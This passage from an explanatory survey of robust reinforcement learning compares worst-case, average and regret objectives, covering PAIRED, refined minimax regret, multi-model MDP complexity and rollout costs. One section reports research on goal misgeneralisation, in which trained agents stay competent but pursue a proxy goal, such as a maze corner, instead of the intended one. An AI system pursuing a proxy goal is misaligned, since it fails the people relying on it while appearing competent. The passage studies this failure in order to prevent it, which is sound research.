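Eysenbach and Levine prove that ε is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode, so a more random policy has a larger guaranteed set. In one of their examples, actions lie between −10 and 10, and the adversary increases the noise and shifts the next state by b. The set covers this change if ½b² + log(8√π) + log 20 is at most the budget per step. The entropy of a policy on that interval is at most log 20, which is less than this sum for every b, so the entropy bound alone does not show that any shift is covered. Eysenbach and Levine also acknowledge that their set differs from the usual relative-entropy sets, and that maximum-entropy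 policies may not be robust over the usual ones.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. In a task where a robot inserts a peg into a hole, the experimenters searched for the worst displacement of the hole. Standard and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded nearly every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and at larger distances both failed. In a pushing task, the experimenters moved the puck partway through the episode, and only the policy with the largest entropy weight handled the larger displacements.

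## Should the worst case be judged by return or by regret?

Most of the worst-case objectives discussed so far depend only on return, so they treat an environment where one policy does badly the same as one where every policy would. The difference matters when the uncertainty set includes a very hard or impossible environment.

### An environment that nobody can solve

In a fifth environment, E, every policy returns 0, perhaps because the robot's motor is dead. With E included, P, Q and R all have a smallest return of 0, so the worst-case objective ranks them equally.

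They still differ in regret. With only P, Q and R available, the best return in D was 65. Suppose a policy built for D alone could achieve a return of 70 there, and the best return in A, B and C is still 100. Columns A to E show each policy's regret.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | E | Largest regret | Smallest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Q | 20 | 20 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
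| R | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Q has the smallest maximum regret, with or without E. The best return in E is 0, so nobody has any regret there.

A designer could remove E, but an almost impossible environment causes nearly the same problem. If R earned 5 in E and Q earned 4, the worst-case objective would rank R above Q, however much more Q earned elsewhere. E also distorts the variance penalty. If all five environments are equally likely and both Q and R earn 0 in E, including E raises the variance from 37.5 to 930 for Q and from 0 to 400 for R. R then overtakes Q at β = 0.038 instead of 0.67, because R's lower returns elsewhere are closer to the 0 in E.

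Maximising the smallest return and minimising the largest regret can lead to different choices only if the best achievable return differs between environments.

Regret also has a drawback, because it depends on policies the designer may never use. Suppose someone finds a policy that earns 160 in A and fails everywhere else. The largest regret becomes 60 for P and 80 for Q, so P now ranks above Q, although neither policy's returns have changed.

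### Training against the largest regret

An adversary that learns to minimise return tends to produce environments like E, from which the policy learns nothing. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained an adversary to maximise regret instead. They connect each approach to an older rule for making decisions when probabilities are unknown. Domain randomisation corresponds to Laplace's principle of treating all cases as equally likely, the worst-case objective to Wald's maximin rule, and their method to Savage's 1951 minimax regret rule.

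Regret requires the best achievable return, which is usually unknown. Their method, PAIRED, therefore trains a second policy, the antagonist, alongside the protagonist that the designer wants to use. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary builds an environment, for example by placing the walls, the goal and the starting point of a maze.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each run several episodes in it.
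3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

In an unsolvable maze the protagonist and the antagonist both earn 0, so the adversary gains nothing by building one. It gains most from the easiest maze that the protagonist fails. The reward for reaching the goal is 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the time limit used. When the protagonist fails, the regret is 0.91 if the antagonist solves the maze in a tenth of the time limit, and 0.28 if it takes four-fifths. As the protagonist masters the easy mazes, the adversary has to move on to harder ones.

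Dennis and colleagues tested the policies on mazes designed by hand. PAIRED, which uses a regret-maximising adversary, did best but still failed most trials, solving 40 per cent in a labyrinth and 18 per cent in a second maze. Policies trained against a return-minimising adversary solved 10 per cent in the labyrinth and none in the second maze, and those trained with domain randomisation solved none in either. In another test, the adversary applied torques to a hopping robot's joints, and the limit on its strength rose over 300 iterations until it was as strong as the robot. The return-minimising adversary then drove the return to zero for the rest of training, while the regret-maximising one kept the task possible. These results come from small networks from 2020.

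The paper proves that the protagonist minimises the largest regret if the game reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist jointly play their best response to the protagonist, but training may never reach such an equilibrium. Two variants that prevented the antagonist and the adversary from coordinating did worse than the original.

A second theorem concerns tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. Suppose that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread within either group, and that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Then every policy that minimises the largest regret also succeeds wherever success is possible. This is because the policy assumed to exist has regret no larger than the spread within a group, which is less than the gap, while any policy that fails in a solvable environment has regret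 at least as large as the gap.

Neither the worst-case nor the average-case objective has this property. If one policy earns 0 in both of two environments and another earns 100 and −1, the worst-case objective selects the first. Dennis and colleagues give an example for the average-case objective with five environments. One policy earns 75 in all of them, and five others each earn 0 in a different environment and 100 in the other four. Under equal probabilities those five average 80, so the average-case objective selects a policy that fails in one environment. It does so under any other probabilities too, because at least one of the five always averages 80 or more. The largest regret is 25 for the steady policy and 100 for each of the others, so minimising the largest regret selects the steady policy.

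*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still relies on this guarantee. But in complex environments the best policy is unknown, as *TRACED* (2025) points out, so practical methods estimate regret.

### Regret that no policy can remove

Minimising the largest regret often leaves several policies tied. For example, a policy Q′ that returned 75 in A, B and C and 65 in D would have a largest regret of 25, the same as Q, although Q returns 5 more in A and B.

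Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show how much such ties can harm performance. In their example, two T-shaped mazes look identical, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The reward is 1 for the correct branch and −1 for the wrong one. A policy that knew which maze it was in would earn 1. Without that knowledge, the policy with the smallest maximum regret picks a branch at random, earns 0 on average, and has a regret of 1 in each maze. The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where the reward and therefore the regret are at most 0.9.

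A policy that guesses at the fork has a largest regret of 1, the lowest possible, whether it solves every ordinary maze or fails them all. Worse, an ideal adversary keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes, where regret is highest, so the policy never practises the mazes it could learn to solve. Large regret is therefore a poor guide to what a policy can still learn when part of that regret is irreducible.

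Their remedy solves a series of games:

1. Find a policy that minimises the largest regret, and note which environments the adversary uses against it.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise in those environments.
3. Minimise the largest regret over the remaining environments, changing the policy only in other situations.
4. Repeat until the adversaries have used every environment.

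The largest regret over all environments stays at its minimum, and the largest regret over the remaining environments never rises from one round to the next.

Minimising the largest regret afresh in every situation can increase regret, as an example from Beukman and colleagues shows. A policy sees a clue that is right 99 per cent of the time, then must bet 100 dollars on which of two environments it is in. Following the clue earns 98 dollars on average in either environment, so the regret is 2. Both environments are still possible after the clue, so a policy that minimises the largest regret from that point, without using the probabilities, bets at random and has a regret of 100.

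The refinement worked well in experiments built to contain irreducible regret. In one, a policy had to choose the correct lever out of 64. The correct lever was shown in some cases and hidden in others, and the rewards were ten times larger when it was hidden. Random guessing has a regret of about 19.7 when the lever is hidden, while regret is at most 2 when it is shown. Standard regret-based training used the hidden cases almost exclusively, and the resulting policy failed even when the correct lever was shown. The refined method solved every case in which the lever was shown and matched the standard method on the hidden ones. On a simulated walking robot, where some environments gave a reward or penalty of 10,000 for an unguessable action, the refined method scored 344 in ordinary walking and the standard method scored 126.

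Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that irreducible regret had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Often one policy could do well in every environment, and crude estimates of regret also hid the problem. They expect it to matter more as the estimates improve and the environments become more complex. Their method also requires knowledge of which situations can arise in which environments. If nothing the policy observes distinguishes A and B from C, the refinement cannot break the tie between Q and Q′. Comparing the second-largest regrets would break it, because they are 20 for Q and 25 for Q′.

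### When training rewards the wrong goal

Rare environments can also determine which goal a policy learns to pursue. For example, a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to go to the corner instead. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, a policy remains competent in new environments but pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares optimising the average-case objective with minimising the largest regret on this problem.

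They consider a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, and a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, and classify environments as follows:

- An environment is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- An environment is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best true return.

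A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, because a mouse can reach the corner and stay there without finding the cheese. In training, a share α of environments is C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the C-distinguishing share rises to α′. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and J(π,e) is the return of policy π in environment e under the true goal.

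Real training never finds the exact optimum, so both theorems allow a shortfall of τ. Theorem 1 covers the average-case objective. If α ≤ τ, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in use and satisfies

E_train[J(π,e)] ≥ (best possible average in training) − τ
E_use[J(π,e)] < (best possible average in use) − α′C

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. In training, it loses nothing in the non-distinguishing environments and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss is at most α. In use, it loses more than C in a share α′ of environments. For example, with α = 0.001, C = 0.5 and α′ = 1, it loses at most 0.001 on average in training but more than 0.5 in use. The theorem shows that such a policy could meet the training criterion, but not that training will produce one.

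Theorem 2 covers regret. If

maxₑ regret(π,e) ≤ (smallest possible maximum regret) + τ

then, for any probabilities over the same environments,

E_use[J(π,e)] ≥ (best possible average in use) − τ

The theorem assumes that the policy observes the environment, as the mouse does when it sees the whole maze. One policy can then be optimal in every environment, so the smallest possible maximum regret is 0. A policy within τ of this minimum has a regret of at most τ in every environment, so its average regret is also at most τ under any distribution over environments. Conversely, a policy whose average return is within τ of the best under every distribution has a maximum regret of at most τ.

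The comparison between the two theorems is somewhat uneven, because keeping the largest regret below τ is much harder than keeping the average loss below τ. In the numerical example, the corner-seeking policy is within 0.001 of the best average, but its largest regret exceeds 0.5. Theorem 2 gives a good reason to minimise the largest regret, but it gives no evidence that a training method will succeed in doing so.

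The guarantee is also weaker when the policy does not observe the environment, as when the hopping robot cannot observe its own mass. The permitted shortfall grows from τ to τ + g, where g is the smallest possible maximum regret minus the smallest possible average regret in use. If P, Q and R are the only choices and only A occurs in use, g is 25 − 0 = 25. Q's return in A could then be up to 25 below the best, and it is 20 below. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues to reduce this gap.

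### Grid worlds with rare distinguishing environments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three types of maze on a 13-by-13 grid:

- **Cheese in the corner.** The proxy goal is to reach the corner.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. Reaching either one ends the episode.
- **Keys and chests.** Each chest needs a key, and only chests earn reward. Training mazes mostly have 3 keys and 10 chests, while test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests. A policy that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting them.

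They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, added 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested every policy on mazes from the distinguishing generator. Domain randomisation represented the average-case objective, and PLR and ACCEL represented regret. PLR stores high-regret mazes drawn from the training distribution and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes random changes to the stored mazes. In the main experiments, these changes could produce a new distinguishing maze by altering the walls of an existing one, but could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

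Policies trained with domain randomisation pursued the wrong goal until α reached about 10 per cent in the corner and key tasks, and about 1 per cent in the dish task. They were still competent, doing well in ordinary mazes and scoring highly on the proxy goal in the test mazes. In the corner task, every regret-based method generalised correctly at α = 1 per cent, and some did so at lower values. The best combination, ACCEL with regret calculated from the exact best return, was robust in all three tasks at every positive α tested, including one distinguishing maze in 100,000.

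Regret-based training took about twice as long because it needs extra rollouts to choose the mazes, but training domain randomisation for longer did not always close the gap. In the dish task, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps at α = 0.001. At lower values of α, it still did worse after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

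The dish task also shows that the rarity of distinguishing mazes is only part of the explanation. The experimenters repeated the dish's position six times in the policy's input but gave the cheese's position only once, which made the proxy easier to learn. When they gave the dish's position only once, all the methods, including domain randomisation, were fairly robust even at small α.

### Where regret-based training failed

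Theorem 2 holds for any α, but the practical methods got worse as distinguishing mazes became rarer. PLR cannot store a maze it has never drawn, and at α = 0 the main version of ACCEL had nothing useful to copy. When the experimenters allowed edits that could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL generalised correctly even at α = 0. Some policies that did well overall still failed at particular cheese positions.

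The clearest failure was in the key task, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it had to estimate the best possible return from the highest return seen so far. Policies rarely earn a high return by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimate was too low in the mazes that mattered. The adversary then chose other mazes more often, and ACCEL made the error worse by copying and editing them.

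An appendix tests the worst-case return in the same setting. Its theorem shows that if no policy can earn much in some environments, a policy can maximise the smallest return and still earn very little in use, because the objective doesn't reward doing better elsewhere than in the hardest environment. In the experiments, modified versions of PLR and ACCEL stored low-return mazes instead of high-regret ones. In the corner task, about 80 per cent of the stored mazes were unsolvable for most values of α, compared with 18 per cent of randomly drawn mazes with the cheese in the corner.

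The resulting policies failed in both ordinary and distinguishing mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues count this as a failure to prevent goal misgeneralisation, but a policy that cannot find cheese in its usual place has hardly learned any goal. The experiment is therefore better evidence about impossible environments than about proxy goals.

### What regret takes for granted

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their case for regret depends on two assumptions. Training must be able to produce the distinguishing environments, although nobody needs to know in advance which ones they are. The reward must also be correct in those environments. Designers are most likely to make mistakes in unusual cases, and if the reward is wrong there, an adversary that seeks high regret may concentrate training on the mistake.

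Regret can also be large when a policy does some good, because it measures the distance from the best possible result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that comparisons with the optimum cannot separate beneficial outcomes from harmful ones. They propose comparing a policy with what would happen if nobody deployed it. Suppose this baseline is 10 in A, B and C, 30 in D and 0 in E. P's regret in D and R's regret in A are both 50, but P's return in D is 10 below the baseline, while R's return in A is 40 above it.

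Marklund and colleagues average over the possible environments, so a rare harm could disappear in the average. A designer could instead maximise the smallest improvement over the baseline. That would rule out P, whose smallest improvement is −10. Q and R would still tie at 0, because neither can improve on the baseline in E.

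## What does it cost to handle each environment as a separate problem?

Calculating regret takes a lot of computation because it requires the best achievable return in every environment, which means solving each environment separately. These solutions can also be used, for example, to measure how far a shared policy falls short of the best possible policy in each environment. But they don't provide the best shared policy, which is much harder to compute.

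### Why a shared policy is harder to find than many separate ones

Suppose a designer knows m environments exactly. They have the same S states and A actions, and every episode lasts T steps.

| Computation | Work |
|---|---|
| Evaluate one policy in every environment | m evaluations of about T·S² operations each |
| Find the best policy for each environment | m optimisations of about T·S²·A operations each |
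| Find the best single policy for all the environments | Exponential in S·T in the worst case, with known methods |

With 20 environments, 4 states, 4 actions and 4 steps, evaluating one policy in every environment takes about 1,300 operations, and finding all 20 specialist policies takes about 5,100. A shared policy chooses one of 4 actions for each of the 16 combinations of state and time step, so there are 4¹⁶ candidates, or about 4.3 billion.

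A single environment is easy to solve because dynamic programming can work backwards from the last step. The best action in a state depends only on what can happen afterwards. With several environments, the best compromise in a state also depends on how often the policy reaches that state in each environment, and therefore on its earlier actions.

For example, suppose a robot is in one of two equally likely buildings and doesn't know which. Turning left leads to a red door in building 1 and a blue door in building 2, and turning right leads to the opposite colours. Pushing a door earns 10 in building 1 and nothing in building 2, while pulling earns 12 in building 2 and nothing in building 1. A program that works backwards and gives the buildings equal weight will pull both doors, because pulling earns 6 on average and pushing earns 5. But a robot that always turns left can tell the buildings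 apart by the colour of the door. If it pushes red doors and pulls blue ones, it averages 11. If it always turns right, it should do the reverse.

In *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues call such a collection of environments a multi-model Markov decision process. Steimle and other co-authors had already proved that finding the shared policy with the highest average return is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that no known algorithm solves quickly in every case. So the difficulty comes from sharing one policy, and arises even with the average-case objective.

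The proof covers policies that assign one fixed action to each state and time step. A policy that uses the full history of the episode may achieve a higher return, but Steimle and colleagues exclude such policies because they are harder to put into practice.

### A bound from solving each environment separately

No shared policy can do better in an environment than the best policy for that environment alone, whose return is J*(e). This gives two upper limits:

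highest possible average ≤ Eₑ[J*(e)]
highest possible worst case ≤ minₑ J*(e)

In the example with policies P and Q, the best returns are 100 in A, B and C and 70 in D, so no shared policy can average more than 92.5 or have a worst case above 70. P's average of 80 is therefore at most 12.5 below the best possible, and Q's worst case of 65 is at most 5 below it. A designer may well decide that a gain of at most 5 points does not justify a long search. The limit of 92.5 also holds for the variance-penalised objective, since the penalty can only lower the score, but it is loose when β is large.

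Steimle and colleagues build an exact search method, called branch-and-bound, on this idea:

1. Solve every environment separately, which gives an upper limit on the average return.
2. Choose a state and time step, and create one branch for each action. Within a branch, every environment has to use that action there.
3. Solve the environments separately again, keeping the fixed actions, to get an upper limit for each branch.
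4. Discard any branch whose limit is below the average return of the best shared policy found so far.
5. Continue from the branch with the highest limit. When the separate solutions in a branch agree everywhere, they form a shared policy.

For the worst-case objective, the program can use the lowest of the separate values as the limit instead of their average.

They tested branch-and-bound on 480 versions of a machine-maintenance problem, with 5, 10 or 20 environments each. In 409 versions, it found a policy and proved within 300 seconds that the policy's average was within 1 per cent of the optimum. A general-purpose solver for integer programs did so in 50. The table shows results for branch-and-bound when the environments differed considerably. The times are averages over ten versions and count unfinished runs as 300 seconds.

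| States, actions, steps | Possible policies | Seconds, 5 environments | Seconds, 20 environments | Largest remaining gap, 20 environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 × 10⁹ | 0.2 | 1.0 | under 1% |
| 4, 8, 4 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3.8 | 47.8 | under 1% |
| 8, 4, 4 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 65.9 | 218.5 | 9.1% |
| 4, 4, 8 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 114.5 | 281.1 | 21.4% |

Doubling the number of actions multiplies the number of policies by about 65,000, while doubling the number of states or steps multiplies it by about 4 billion. The number of environments, m, matters less. Each branch needs m separate solutions, so the worst-case running time grows in proportion to m. Even so, a problem with eight states was often too large to solve within the time limit, and Steimle and colleagues expect no exact method to scale well.

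When the environments were very similar, branch-and-bound finished within about 0.1 seconds at every size. It started from the best policy for a single averaged environment, which was often already close to optimal. The general-purpose solver started from the same policy and solved only the 50 versions where that policy was already within 1 per cent of the limit from the separate solutions. Merging the environments is therefore a good shortcut if they are nearly alike and the objective is the average. The separate solutions can show whether the shortcut is good enough in a particular case.

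### Settling for a local optimum

Larger problems need approximate methods. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, correct the mistake in the example of the two buildings, where the program gave both buildings equal weight at every door. Their method, CADP, starts with any policy and repeats two sweeps:

1. Going forwards, calculate for every state and time step the probability that the robot is there and in environment e, under the current policy.
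2. Going backwards, choose the action in each state with the highest return, weighting the environments by those probabilities.

Suppose the current policy turns left and pulls both doors. In the forward sweep, the robot reaches the red door only in building 1, so the backward sweep changes the action at that door to a push. The average return rises from 6 to 11, which equals the upper limit from the separate solutions. The work in each sweep is proportional to m.

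The average return never falls from one round to the next, but the method can stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. If turning right earned an extra 1 in both buildings, the best policy would turn right, pull red doors and push blue ones, for an average of 12. A program that already turned left would stay at 11, because changing only the turn would make its actions at both doors wrong, and changing its action at either door would lose the reward behind it.

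CADP maximises the average return. Su and Petrik prove that it never does worse than an earlier method that keeps the weights fixed, and report that it does substantially better than existing methods on several benchmark problems. They note that nearly all objectives that use a probability distribution over environments to balance the average against the worst case lead to intractable problems.

### Rectangularity

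The pure worst case becomes much easier if the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others. This property is called rectangularity. It means that if one transition rule is possible in state 1 and another is possible in state 2, an environment that combines them must also be in the uncertainty set. Iyengar's robust dynamic programming relies on it. In the version where each state-action pair has its own set U(s,a) of possible transition probabilities, the program calculates

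v(s) = maxₐ min over p in U(s,a) of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′)·v(s′) ]

The adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in other states, so the program can find the worst case one state at a time. If each set lists m possibilities, each update compares all m. The total work is about the same as solving m environments separately, even though the possibilities combine across states into far more than m environments.

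The extra environments in a rectangular set can also make the policy too cautious. Suppose a robot can cross ten floor tiles, exactly one of which is slippery, and nobody knows which. Crossing earns 100 minus 5 for each slippery tile, and a detour earns 80. There are ten possible environments, and crossing earns 95 in all of them. A rectangular set treats each tile separately, so it contains all 1,024 combinations of slippery and dry tiles. In the worst one, every tile is slippery and crossing earns 50. Maximising the worst-case return therefore leads to the detour, which earns 15 less than crossing in every environment that can occur.

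Steimle and colleagues make the same objection. But the rectangular result is still a lower bound, so a designer can compare it with the upper bound from the separate solutions to see how much the independence assumption might be reducing performance.

Even with rectangularity, dynamic programming fails if the objective mixes the worst case with expected performance in a nominal environment, the designer's best guess. Xu and Mannor show this with a small example in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*. An episode begins on route 1 or route 2, with equal probability. In the nominal environment, route 1 leads directly to a reward of 10, but in the worst case it leads to a junction. Route 2 always leads to the junction. At the junction, a safe action earns 5, while a risky one earns 8 in the nominal environment and 4 in the worst case. The objective is the sum of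 the nominal return and the worst-case return.

| Route | Safe action at the junction | Risky action at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 10 + 5 = 15 | 10 + 4 = 14 |
| Route 2 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 8 + 4 = 12 |

The best policy plays safe after route 1 and takes the risk after route 2, and it averages 13.5. A policy without memory has to do the same thing at the junction whichever route the robot took, so it scores 12.5 if it plays safe and 13 if it takes the risk. Route 1 never leads to the junction in the nominal environment, so a robot that arrives that way has learned that it is in the bad one. The door colours gave the other robot information in the same way, but here the policy has to remember the route.

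Xu and Mannor conclude that the mixed objective may be intractable in general when transition probabilities are uncertain. When only the rewards are uncertain, they can calculate every efficient compromise with a form of linear programming.

### Mean-variance planning

Variance penalties are hard to optimise even in one known environment. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy can reach a given mean return while keeping the variance of a single episode's return below a given limit.

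The proof takes the puzzle of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal totals and expresses it as a decision process. Half the time, the episode ends immediately with a return of 0. Otherwise, the policy visits one state for each number and either adds the number to its return or subtracts it. The variance is zero only if the return is also 0 in the second case, so the added and subtracted numbers must have equal totals. For 3, 5 and 8, the policy can add 8 and subtract 3 and 5. An algorithm that could always tell quickly whether zero variance is possible would therefore solve the puzzle quickly too.

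The same construction shows that penalising variance between environments is hard for deterministic policies. Suppose one environment always returns 0 and the other contains the sequence of numbers. The variance of J(π,e) is then zero only if the policy solves the puzzle. A random policy can avoid the difficulty by adding or subtracting each number with equal probability, because its expected return is then 0 in both environments. The variance of a single episode's return would still be large, so this doesn't help with the original problem.

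The puzzle is hard only when the numbers are large. For some kinds of policy, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give algorithms that are practical when rewards are small whole numbers. But if the policy depends only on the current state and time step, the problem is NP-hard even when every reward is −1, 0 or 1.

These results limit what an algorithm can guarantee across all possible problems. Gradient methods may still find good policies for a particular robot, but there is no general guarantee that these are the best policies.

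### Counting rollouts

In reinforcement learning, the algorithm usually has no access to the transition probabilities, so it must estimate each J(π,e) from rollouts. At ε = 0.1, EPOpt trains on only about 24 of the 240 rollouts in each update and uses the other 216 only to identify the worst tenth. Those 216 can take up to 216,000 simulated steps.

Testing can take more computation than training. Tanabe and colleagues tested M2TD3 on a grid with ten values of each uncertain parameter and ran 30 rollouts at every point. The number of environments grows tenfold with each extra parameter. The last column of the table shows how luck affects the measured worst case. It gives the expected result for the hypothetical policy that, in every environment, fails in one episode out of five and has a true expected return of 80.

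| Uncertain parameters | Environments tested | Rollouts per policy | Training steps | Expected measured minimum (true value 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 300 | 2 million | 68 |
| 2 | 100 | 3,000 | 4 million | 60 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 5 million | 54 |

If each rollout lasts 1,000 steps, testing one policy on a task with three parameters takes 30 million steps, six times as many as training it. Tanabe's team trained ten policies with each method on each task, so testing each method on a task takes ten times as many rollouts as testing a single policy.

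The measured minimum falls as the grid grows because the lowest of many noisy averages is usually an unlucky one. Comparing worst-case figures from grids of different sizes is therefore misleading. The measured minimum can also favour a policy with steady returns over one with more random returns, even if their expected returns are the same in every environment. A designer can correct most of the error with little extra computation by running fresh rollouts in the environment that came out worst and reporting only those. For the imagined policy, the new average would have an expected value of 80. If the first round picked the wrong environment, the corrected figure will tend to be somewhat too high. A grid can also miss a bad environment that lies between its points, and more rollouts at the same points will not reveal it.

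Training a specialist for each of the 1,000 environments in the largest grid, at 2 million steps each, would take 2 billion steps. That is 400 times as many as M2TD3 used to train one policy on a task with three parameters.

### Estimating the best possible return

The exact value of J*(e) is sometimes easy to calculate. In their maze experiments, Beukman and colleagues found the shortest path to the goal and calculated the highest possible return from its length. For a simulated robot, they trained a policy without disturbances until it stopped improving, then used its return. Computing exact regret is intractable in general, so most methods use a substitute that takes less computation.

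PAIRED avoids a separate optimisation for every environment by training one extra policy, the antagonist, across all of them and running several extra rollouts in each. Dennis and colleagues found that comparing the antagonist's highest return with the protagonist's average return reduced noise.

Using the antagonist's highest return overestimates regret when returns depend on luck. If both policies earn 100 in four episodes out of five and 0 in the fifth, the antagonist's best result over several episodes is almost always 100, while the protagonist averages 80. The estimated regret is then about 20, although the two policies are identical. The estimate is too low when neither policy has learned to solve an environment that can be solved. Both earn 0, so a difficult maze gets the same estimate of 0 as an impossible one.

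Training also guarantees little if the antagonist is poor. For equilibria in which the adversary and the antagonist do not coordinate their responses, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment.

Other methods don't need a second policy. Using the highest return seen so far in each environment as the estimate takes almost no extra computation, but the estimate can be too low, as it was for ACCEL in the task with keys and chests. It can also be too high if that return came from a lucky episode.

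Another option, called positive value loss, averages the critic's prediction errors at the steps where the outcome was better than predicted, on the assumption that the policy can still improve there. It can be very different from regret. If a policy always gets a return of 20 in an environment where 70 is possible, and the critic has learned to predict 20, the positive value loss is zero while the regret is 50. If returns vary by chance, the positive value loss stays above zero even for an optimal policy.

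### Sharing work between environments

Neighbouring environments often have similar dynamics, so a program can reuse much of what it learns. M2TD3 does this with a critic that takes the environment's parameters as an input. How much this helps depends on the critic's accuracy. Its predictions are likely to be worst in environments the program has rarely visited, which often include the rare bad ones.

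A designer could also train specialists and then train one policy to imitate all of them. The specialists can train in parallel, and their returns can be used to estimate J*(e) when calculating regret. This approach doesn't reduce the number of separate problems unless one specialist covers a group of similar environments. The approach works best if the final policy can observe which environment it is in.

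Without that information, the specialists may recommend different actions in the same state, and imitation settles the disagreement poorly. If the specialists for A, B and C choose one action and the specialist for D chooses another, a policy that imitates them equally will use the first action about three quarters of the time, even if that action is disastrous in D and the choice barely matters in the other three. Averaging can be even worse when actions are continuous. If one specialist steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average of their actions steers straight into it. Branch-and-bound also starts from specialists, but it settles each disagreement by comparing the returns of the possible actions in all the environments.

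Successor features save many rollouts when environments differ only in their rewards and each reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as deliveries and collisions. The program estimates how much of each feature a policy will accumulate, then calculates the policy's return for any weights without new rollouts or further approximation. For example, if a policy averages 10 deliveries and 2 collisions, and the reward is 5 per delivery, its return is 30 when the penalty is 10 per collision and −10 when the penalty is 30.

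The same estimates help find new policies. The program keeps a library of policies and, in each state, takes the action with the highest predicted return under any of them. It does not need to retrain for every new reward function.

*Robust Successor Features* (2026) extends this to environments with different dynamics, if each transition rule is also a weighted combination of known components. The extension is only approximate because, when the program uses a stored policy's estimates in a new environment, it applies the new dynamics to the first step and the old dynamics to all later ones.

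The resulting error can be large over long episodes. The paper bounds the loss in return by several terms, one of which is

2γκR / (1 − γ)³

R is an upper limit on the size of the reward at each step, and κ is an upper limit on the total difference in next-state probabilities between the new environment and the most dissimilar one in the library. With γ = 0.99, this term is about 2 million times κR, while no two policies can differ in return by more than 200R. The bound is therefore informative only if κ is below about 0.0001. The paper's experiments change the probability of a successful move from 0.95 to 0.65, which gives a total difference of 0.6.

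The experiments use a 3-by-4 grid in which moves sometimes slip sideways. The program trained on four environments, which combined two slip rates with two penalties per step, and then chose actions for 620 combinations, most of them new. Averaged over all 620, it chose the optimal action in 93.6 per cent of states. An earlier successor-feature method, which had the same training data but no representation of the dynamics, chose it in 86.7 per cent. The earlier method's predictions were most accurate at a slip rate near the average of its two training rates, much as if it had merged its environments into one.

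Dynamic programming could solve all 620 of these tiny environments exactly in very little time, so the results show that the idea works but not yet that it saves much computation. In the main test, the program received the true slip rate and step cost of each new environment, so it was producing a specialist for each one with almost no extra computation. This could greatly reduce the computation needed to estimate J*(e) for regret, but a robot that cannot observe the friction of the floor still needs a shared policy.

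## How much average performance does robustness cost?

A shared policy has to compromise between environments, and one that does better in the worst environments usually gets lower returns in the others. The size of this loss depends on the problem and, in experiments with neural networks, on how well the training worked. In those experiments, a loss caused by poor training is easily mistaken for one caused by the robust objective.

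### The frontier between average and worst-case return

Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its mean return over the environments on one axis and its lowest return on the other. In the example with environments A to D, policy P is at (80, 20), Q at (75, 65) and R at (50, 50). Q beats R on both measures, while P has a higher mean return than Q but a lower lowest return. The frontier consists of the policies for which no alternative is better on one measure without being worse on the other. If P, Q and R are the only choices, P and Q form the frontier, and moving from P to Q lowers the mean return by 5 points and raises the lowest return by 45.

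Engineers often call this kind of loss the price of robustness, but they don't always measure it in average performance. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025), which credits the concept to Bertsimas and Sim, measures the loss in the nominal scenario, the designer's best guess. By that measure, choosing Q over P loses 20 points if A is the nominal environment and gains 45 if D is.

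Suppose one program finds the policy π_avg with the highest mean return, and another finds the policy π_wc with the highest minimum. Then, by definition,

mean(π_avg) ≥ mean(π_wc)
min(π_wc) ≥ min(π_avg)

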